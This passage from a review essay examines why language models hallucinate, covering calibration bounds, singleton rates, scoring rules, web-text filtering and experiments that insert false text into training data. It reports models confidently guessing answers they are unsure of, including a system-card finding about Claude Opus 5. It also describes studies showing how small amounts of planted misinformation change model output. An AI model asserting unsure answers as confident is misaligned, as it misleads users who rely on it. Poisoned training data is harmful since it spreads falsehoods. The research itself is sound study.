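The fraction is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. The last term, $\delta = |\hat p(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|$, is the difference between the share of the model's output that falls in $\mathcal{A}$ and the share of the training text that does, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses above the threshold.

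Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday, can't decline to answer, and gives each of 365 days the same probability. The question has 364 wrong answers, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all. This misclassifies only the true dates, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is one half. No response is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, and the true rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

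### Why pretraining keeps $\delta$ small

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If the training text always gives a date, all of this model's output is above the threshold and all of the text is below it, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound is negative.

Such a model is badly calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and requiring $\delta$ to be near zero is a weaker form of calibration that applies at a single threshold. Kalai and colleagues show why training with log loss should bring $\delta$ near zero. Suppose one multiplies the probability of every response above the threshold by a factor $s$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. At $s = 1$, the log loss changes with $s$ at a rate whose magnitude is exactly $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a slightly larger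 or smaller $s$ would lower the loss, so training isn't finished.

The same pressure made the headline network in the Gigaword section add weekdays as often as the editors did. It doesn't depend on the network's architecture or on writing one word at a time, so these errors would occur even without exposure bias.

### Birthdays that appear once

The theorem is useful only if we can estimate how poor a model's judgments will be. We can do this for facts that nothing else in the text helps to predict, such as people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues call these arbitrary facts, and they estimate how many a model will lack from how many appear exactly once in its training data.

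The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a dataset are about people whose birthdays it gives only once. If one birthday statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the dataset doesn't give that person's birthday. A new birthday statement from the same kind of text should therefore have about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the dataset.

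For those people, a calibrated model still gives a date about as often as writers do, because it has learned how people write about birthdays and the writers knew the dates. It guesses, and is wrong 364 times out of 365. The formal result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \frac{2}{K}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $K$ is again the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt, and $\mathrm{sr}$, the singleton rate, is the number of prompts that the data answer exactly once, divided by $N$. With a singleton rate of 20%, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model (one that has had only pretraining) to be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays.

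That figure is rounded. For a calibrated model trained on 100 million birthday statements, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18.0%. The minimum falls to 7.7% for a million statements, and for 100,000 the formula gives no useful minimum. The bound is loose for small datasets, and the real rate should be nearer 20%. It need not be higher, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every date it has seen and guesses the others at random. With the same singleton rate, that model's error rate is about 19.9%, subject to sampling error.

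In this ideal case, the model makes errors about people it has never read about, not those it has read about once. The 20% figure applies only if users ask about the same mix of people as appears in the training text. The model would make fewer errors on questions about celebrities and more on questions about private individuals.

### Adding false text

Both papers accept that false training text causes hallucination. Kalai and Vempala write that false and outdated statements are certainly factors, but not the only ones. Kalai and colleagues list false text under "garbage in, garbage out". They give no theorem for it because they think it obvious that a model can repeat errors in its training text, and they expect these repeated errors to push real error rates above their bound.

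Errors from missing dates and errors from wrong dates can add up. Suppose that 20% of questions are about people whose birthdays aren't in the training data, and that 5% of the dates the model learned are wrong. The model will then get about 20% of questions wrong because it never learned the date, and another 4% because it repeats a wrong date from the data. Perfect fact-checking would remove the 4%. Deleting every birthday that appears once wouldn't remove the other 20%, since users would still ask about those people.

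A model that does not know someone's birthday is in much the same position as one summarising an article that omits Mikel Arteta's first name, but the summariser can check its output against the article. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict or add to a source it has been given, because if a program can detect such errors, it can also filter them out. In their theorem, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ can then be close to zero, and the bound disappears. The theory therefore applies best where a model answers from memory, and it does not replace noise as an explanation of the hallucinations in XSum or WikiBio.

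Models trained on error-free text can also make errors in tasks with a source if they are poor at judging which outputs are correct. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The two models probably had similar training data, so bad data is an unlikely cause of the difference. The networks that misread ToTTo's tables after training on almost entirely faithful references may have failed for a similar reason.

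### What the rare-fact bound leaves unexplained

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. One court case ended in a $5,000 fine after lawyers cited precedents that did not exist. Kalai and Vempala point out that their bound does not explain why models invent the titles of books and articles. Publications usually appear many times, in other papers' references, on their authors' web pages and in indexes, so few are singletons. They suggest that models may invent titles because they don't have enough capacity to store all the real ones.

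The lower bound on the hallucination rate is much higher for trivia, such as a post that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain café last Tuesday. If half of such posts report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the posts of this kind it writes. Few users want such posts, so a high hallucination rate here matters less than a low one for medicines or court cases.

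A model can also get a fact wrong when its training data state it clearly, as Ravichander and colleagues found with the universities that US senators attended. The ideal model behind the 19.9% figure would have memorised these facts. Real models forget and confuse facts, so the singleton rate is a lower bound on the total error rate and may be a poor estimate of it.

### Does the bound hold for real models?

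These results depend heavily on models being calibrated, and the evidence that they are is narrow. Both papers reproduce an OpenAI chart in which the pretrained GPT-4 is well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning is less so. The chart covers only multiple-choice questions with four options, not free writing. Kalai and Vempala's bound requires calibration over whole facts rather than single words, and they concede that this may be impossible to measure in practice because there are so many ways to state a fact.

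A language model also does not have to be calibrated. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues use this example to reject the popular conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. Their result concerns base models, and later training can reduce errors while making the model less calibrated.

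*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* left out prompts and the option of declining to answer, so it was easy to object that a model could just say it didn't know. The 2025 version includes both. Having "I don't know" in some of the training text helps little, because a calibrated model learns to say it as often as the writers did. What the writers didn't know may differ from what the model doesn't know, and fine-tuning experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest that the two must match for a model to learn when to decline.

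The mathematical argument also needs an assumption about facts missing from the data. In one version of the earlier bound, the error term grows with the size of the training set, so for a large enough corpus the bound guarantees nothing. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this might raise hopes of avoiding hallucination by collecting more text. Kalai and Vempala remove the problem by assuming that, given the data, every unseen statement is equally likely to appear. This assumption is reasonable for birthdays but less so for partly predictable facts, such as what a person with regular habits had for lunch.

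Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship experimentally. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes the result as a success for the theory because changing how much of the training data was new changed hallucination in the predicted direction. But Miao and Kearns couldn't derive a formula for the actual hallucination rate from the bound. Effect sizes varied considerably with model type, capacity and data, so they draw only qualitative conclusions. Their work supports the mechanism, but gives no reason to expect that a large model whose data have 20% singletons will make errors exactly 20% of the time.

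Other theorists have found that avoiding errors can limit what a model can write. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies algorithms that see examples from an unknown formal language and must produce new ones. For some collections of languages, an algorithm can succeed if it is allowed to keep making errors at a limited rate, but not if it must eventually stop making them.

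### Scoring that rewards guessing

Many of these errors remain after later training, even though it may be able to remove them. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so declining to answer can never score higher than guessing, however unsure the model is.

Suppose two models are tested on 1,000 birthdays, and both can correctly answer 800. One declines to answer the other 200 and scores 800. The other guesses and makes about 199 false statements, but it scores about half a point more on average, so a leaderboard would rank it slightly higher.

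Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine use right-or-wrong scoring and give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with some hallucination. The researchers argue that adding more specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

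Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in each question. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering has a positive expected score when the model's probability $q$ of being right satisfies

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $q > t$. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and the guesser in the example falls to about 601 while the other model stays at 800. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points and the guesser ends up near −995. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Several national examinations, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties of this kind.

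The arithmetic is beyond dispute, and Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial. The causal claim is harder to establish, because they didn't train models under different scoring rules, and a public leaderboard affects a model only through what its developers choose to train for. The best support for the claim is the reinforcement learning experiment by Kang and colleagues, described in the previous section. It used one small model but changed only the scoring.

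### Models that can look things up

Access to a search engine considerably weakens the rare-fact bound. A birthday that a model has not memorized may be on a web page, and once the model has the page, its task is to be faithful to that source. Kalai and Vempala see their result as a reason to let models consult a database of facts, even one built entirely from the training data.

Kalai and colleagues reply that search does not eliminate hallucination, because right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing, and looking things up doesn't help with mistakes such as miscounting letters. This reply supports their argument about scoring more than it supports their argument about rare facts, since the singleton rate of the pretraining data has little bearing on a question that the model answers from a page it has just retrieved.

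### Error rates in recent models

Developers publish some relevant results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays press reports of OpenAI's figures, gives average hallucination rates of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. It also reports that web browsing lowered the rate for GPT-5.2. These models are now about a year old or older. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tests hallucination on cases that users had flagged, so the results can't be compared with rates on ordinary questions.

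Higher benchmark scores don't guarantee fewer false statements. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, came second on a prominent index of overall ability. But *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology magazine 极客公园, reports complaints from developers that the model hallucinates more. Complaints made within hours of a release are weak evidence, but they are what we would expect if model developers were training for the wrong scores.

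In a 2026 system card, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Ignorance alone doesn't explain these guesses, because the model had some indication that it might be wrong and could have said so.

Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessor, Mythos 5, to decline factual questions that it had to answer from memory. Anthropic reports that it gave more right answers and also more wrong ones, and that its net accuracy score was slightly lower. A test that counted only right answers would have ranked Mythos 5.1 above Mythos 5.

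## Web text for pretraining: what filtering changes

The theory in the previous section assumes that all the training text is true. Real models learn mostly from web pages, which contain false statements along with spam, menus and garbled code. Developers discard most of this text before training and call the rest high quality, but their filters don't check whether a page is true. Most experiments on filtering measure log loss or exam scores, not false statements.

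### How developers filter web pages

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual filtering steps. Developers first apply simple rules, such as the one used for C4, an early dataset, which removed lines that didn't end with a punctuation mark. They also delete duplicate pages, which reduces memorisation, and many now use a classifier to score each page for quality. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five common filters to the same sample of Common Crawl in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*.

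| Filter | What it keeps | Share of text kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop words | Pages that use common English words such as "the" and "of" at least twice | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier recognises as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these three rules and others like them | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

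To build a quality classifier, developers take a small set of documents they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles or answers to instructions, and train a program to tell them apart from ordinary web pages. They then keep the pages that the program finds most similar to the good set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier of this kind would give page $x$ the score

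$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{good}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ are the probabilities of finding such a page in the good set and on the web. The score is high for pages that are typical of the good set and unusual on the web. Truth affects it only if the classifier can recognise a false statement, and the classifiers in use are too small to know many facts.

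FineWeb-Edu, a widely used dataset, scores web pages for educational value with a classifier of 110 million parameters. The classifier is trained to predict the ratings, from 0 to 5, that a large language model gave a sample of pages. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested how much such scores depend on style. A language model restructured 100,000 web pages to look like Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep the information unchanged, and three classifiers scored both versions. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of the pages went from a failing score to a passing one. The restructuring may have altered some facts, but it didn't include fact-checking, so the higher scores probably come from the new style.

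Busa-Fekete and colleagues write that developers use quality filtering "to ensure accuracy". Their own filter, however, uses FineWeb-Edu's question about educational value, so a clear, well-organised lesson that teaches a misconception could pass. They tested the filter on eight benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge.

### Random and corrupted text

Some web text is gibberish, which can come from decoding errors or abandoned websites. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) mixed random tokens into the 8-billion-token OpenWebText collection so that noise made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on each version and measured its log loss on clean text. The loss rose by only 0.2% with 5% noise and about 1% with 20%.

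Their explanation is that gibberish and real text have no contexts in common. After a few random tokens, a model can predict that more will follow, and learning them has little effect on its predictions for ordinary sentences. The translation networks that seemed to hallucinate on only one kind of text may have separated noise in a similar way. The unsupported weekdays in the headline example are different because they appear in the same contexts as clean text.

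Ru and colleagues also used the models' internal representations to classify texts by topic or sentiment. Average accuracy was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. It fell to 69.8% when the random tokens came from a narrow part of the vocabulary, although that model had a lower loss on clean text than the model trained with evenly spread noise. The drop disappeared when a small neural network replaced the linear classifier. They didn't check text the models wrote, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about hallucination.

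Mohri and colleagues added pages with their words in random order to the training data, using up to eight shuffled pages for every normal one. A model with 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss with moderate amounts of shuffled text than without any. They suggest that shuffled pages are still useful because related words, such as "France" and "Paris", still appear together. The benefit disappeared on the first token of a page, where no earlier text shows whether the page is shuffled. This fits the explanation that noise does little harm if a model can detect it from the context.

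### Low-quality text and the dispute over filtering

Most of the pages that filters remove are advertisements, lists of links, forum posts and pages in other languages, not gibberish or false text. Mohri and colleagues tested whether removing these pages helps. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made the five filtered versions in the table above, and trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each, repeating the data as often as needed.

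With little computing power, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. But for models of 330 million parameters or more, it eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version. A strict filter leaves so little text that a large model has to train on it many times, and it learns less from each repetition. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of the sample. To check whether this had made the comparison unfair, Mohri and colleagues gave that filter 100 million tokens, and the unfiltered sample still did better.

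The computation needed for unfiltered text to beat filtered text grows quickly with the amount of text. For all 240 trillion tokens in their copy of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would beat the RefinedWeb filter at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite and ten times the 2030 figure in one forecast they mention. The estimate is also a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. They agree that filtering is still important when computing power is limited, as it is for every developer for now.

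Filtering web text improved benchmark scores in two studies. Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each, and the models trained on filtered text did significantly better than those trained on randomly selected text. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering usually raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

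But stricter filtering often made models worse at predicting the good documents that the filter used as its standard. In one test, Nait Saada and colleagues filtered the web to build a large "good" set, and a model trained on this set scored 50.1%. They then used the set as the standard for a second, stricter round of filtering, and a model trained on the result scored 53.8%. They conclude that the classifier helps mainly by removing bad pages, and that it should be seen only as a way to fit the training data better to the benchmarks.

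None of these experiments measured hallucination. Benchmark scores can rise because a model reasons better or knows more, without any change in how often it makes things up. Log loss is an even weaker measure of truthfulness, because loss on ordinary web text also falls when a model gets better at predicting the errors in that text.

Mohri and colleagues accept that some text does harm, and they expect a model to learn the wrong capital if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. But they argue that Common Crawl contains relatively little text of this kind. To check, they searched the crawl for pages related to exam questions and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the right answer. For astronomy questions, an average of 2.03 pages supported the answer and 0.14 contradicted it. For medical genetics, the figures were 2.80 and 0.23. The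 check was very small. Few people hold strong false beliefs about genetics exam questions, and the ratio could be much worse for vaccines or home remedies.

They also work out when a filter should make answers more accurate. Suppose a model answers a question by taking a kind of vote among similar training statements, and a share $P$ of them give the right answer. Let $r$ be the fraction of wrong statements that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right ones that it keeps. After filtering, the share of right statements is

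$$P' = \frac{P}{P + (1-P)\,r}$$

so the filter helps only if $r$ is below 1. If 80% of the statements are right and the filter keeps a tenth of both kinds, the share stays at 80%. If it keeps a tenth of the right statements and a fiftieth of the wrong ones, the share rises to 95%. If it keeps a tenth of the right ones and 15% of the wrong ones, because the wrong ones are better written, the share falls to 73%. A quality classifier therefore makes a model more accurate only if false pages also tend to look worse than true ones.

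The formula assumes that some correct statements remain after filtering. A filter that discards 98% of the text may delete the only page that gives someone's birthday, and the theorem of Kalai and colleagues suggests that a calibrated model would then guess the date. Strict filtering could therefore increase hallucination about rare facts even if everything it keeps is true.

### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

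A widespread misconception usually appears in normal, readable sentences, so neither a filter nor a model can easily detect it as noise. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions about subjects including health, law and superstition that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. They designed the questions to draw out imitative falsehoods, the errors that a model repeats from its training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version answered that the mirror would shatter.

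People judged the answers. The best model, a GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful, and in one family the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions worded the same way, so the form of the questions doesn't explain the trend. We would expect this trend if models were copying common errors, because larger models fit their training text more closely.

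TruthfulQA measures false statements directly, unlike the filtering experiments. But Lin and colleagues didn't change the training data, so they couldn't show that particular falsehoods in it caused the false answers. They also dropped questions GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which lowers GPT-3's score, although the same trend appeared in models they hadn't used to select questions.

The models are now more than five years old, and most had received no training after pretraining. Lin and colleagues expected that fine-tuning with goals other than imitating web text would help more than making models larger. When they added models with such training to the results, including InstructGPT, these models did better but remained well behind the human. Developers now give their chatbots a great deal of this training, so the finding that larger models are less truthful may not apply to them.

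The underlying problem in pretraining persists. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a newer test in which the prompt contains obvious truths and falsehoods, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and the model must then judge surprising truths and common misconceptions. The paper reports that during pretraining, models switch back and forth between following what is true and following what sounds true, without steady improvement. The test covers only these judgements, not the text the models write.

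### Scattered and consistent errors

Some false statements are easier to learn than others. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) trained networks from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one dataset, while in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

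Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have produced, and measured what share of the probability went to the correct one:

$$S = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1 + \dots + p_n}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability that the network gives the correct solution, and $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the probabilities of the wrong ones. A network that copied its data exactly would score 50%. A network with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% with random errors, somewhat better than copying, and 48.8% with a consistent false rule, about the same as copying. The small shortfall comes from the false solutions being slightly shorter. Larger networks, with up to 3 billion parameters, scored 54–57% with random errors and 49–51% with a consistent rule. Networks with 26 million parameters or fewer did not favor correct solutions in this test.

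Krestnikov also varied the number of random errors per problem. The next table uses a larger set of problems (4,565 instead of 2,569), so its first row shows 56.3% rather than 59.0%.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share expected from copying | Measured share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The correct solution kept an advantage even when four out of five solutions were wrong, but its share fell steadily as the noise increased. When the errors followed a consistent rule, networks favored the more common solution. They favored the false solution in 72% of cases when it made up 60% of the data, and in 90% when it made up 80%.

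The contrast between random errors and a false rule is larger when the networks always choose the most likely next character. Under this method, the 86-million-parameter network trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, and the one trained with a false rule solved 35.5%. Random errors spread probability across many wrong solutions, so the correct one can be the most likely even if the network has no preference for it. Krestnikov mistook this effect for a much stronger preference for truth in an earlier version of the paper and has withdrawn that claim.

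Typing errors and careless mistakes resemble random errors because they differ from page to page. A myth is more like a consistent false rule, since thousands of pages repeat the same claim. Krestnikov found something similar with Wikipedia text after replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in one set of paragraphs. Networks trained on equal amounts of original and altered text did not prefer the original. This suggests that a filter should look for errors that many pages share, but these are the errors that comparing pages is least likely to reveal. However, networks did prefer the correct answers to one of Krestnikov's consistent rules, and the reason is unclear.

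### How much false text does it take?

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, measured how different amounts of false text affect models that already know the right answers. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the share that gave a particular wrong answer. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer to 5–9% of questions. This rose to 27–33% when half were false and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. At every level, roughly 25–35% of answers matched neither the correct answer nor the false one. With half the statements false, about 40% of the answers that matched one or the other were false, slightly less than the share in the data, and the models' earlier knowledge may have protected them a little.

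The training text contained only statements about these facts, so the percentages don't apply to the web as a whole. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used real falsehoods in a more natural setting. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

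Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on general text in which 1.76% of the tokens came from the misleading posts, from corrected versions of the same posts, or from neutral text. They then prompted the models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. After training on the misleading posts, 15 of 36 answers included claims of arson arrests, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Most of these claims appeared in answers to prompts that didn't mention arson. Across three training runs with the misleading posts, the count varied between 2 and 8 out of 12, so the exact rate is uncertain, but neither comparison group exceeded 1 in 12 in any run. Because the three groups differed only in the inserted text, this is good evidence that false web text causes false output. It is also a small example of successful cleaning, since correcting the posts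 prevented most of the false claims.

Benchmarks can miss this kind of damage. In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about capital cities and another on true ones. Accuracy on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, fell by 4.4 points after training on the false statements and by 4.1 after training on the true ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Almost all of the loss came from the extra training, so a developer would not have detected the false capitals from the MMLU score.

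The measured effect of a falsehood also depends on the test. Training on 1,000 false statements about each capital made eight models prefer the false answer on 96–100% of direct questions. In a game where a program used the models' yes-or-no answers to choose a capital from eight cities, the same training raised how often the program chose the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Total errors rose more, because a mix of true and false answers sometimes led the program to a third city.

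Medical misinformation can have an effect in far smaller amounts. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues put false medical statements into a popular training dataset. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, reports that making as little as 0.001% of the training data false (one token in 100,000) significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The study measured harm, not a general hallucination rate, and the models may have been no less accurate on other subjects.

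This result is less surprising given that the 0.001% is a share of the whole dataset. The false statements concerned selected medical topics, so they must have made up a much larger share of the text on those topics. Churina and colleagues' percentages, by contrast, refer only to statements about the facts they tested. For any given question, the share of false statements among the pages that discuss it probably matters more than their share of the whole web. A model trained on a dataset that is 99.99% accurate could still learn a dangerous error about a subject that few pages cover.

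### Rewriting, labelling and curating for accuracy

Some developers have language models rewrite web pages in a clearer style before training. This can make badly written text more useful, but a model instructed to preserve the information also preserves its errors. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment suggests that rewriting pages before filtering could let more falsehoods through, because a false page in the style of Wikipedia is more likely to pass the filter. In the projects they cite, developers rewrote only pages that had already passed. To remove falsehoods, rewriting would have to include a fact check, as it does in Evidence Rewrite, a method for fine-tuning data described in the section on Wizard of Wikipedia. Checking every claim in trillions of tokens would take far more computation than scoring each page once.

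Another option is to keep unreliable pages but label them, as Filippova did with noisy biographies. This would help most if false statements tend to appear on the same pages, because a page's label would then help indicate whether each statement on it is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) looked for such clustering in news articles whose events annotators had marked as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were marked certainly false, and two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is indirect because such labels normally record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a bridge did not collapse would contain a "false" event. If false statements cluster in the same way, a model could also learn to judge a page's reliability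 without a label, by treating one false claim as evidence of more.

As with WikiBio, labels can't remove the errors in the cleanest group. A myth that appears in newspapers and textbooks would also be labelled "reliable".

Developers who describe how they choose good text tend to define it by its effect on benchmark scores. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on models for phones and other small devices, starts from the idea that text that improves a model's performance should also be good for training a quality classifier. The examples for its classifier include school materials, textbook-style text written by language models, and pages that a language model had scored above 4. Such text may well contain fewer errors than an average web page, but higher benchmark scores don't show whether it does.
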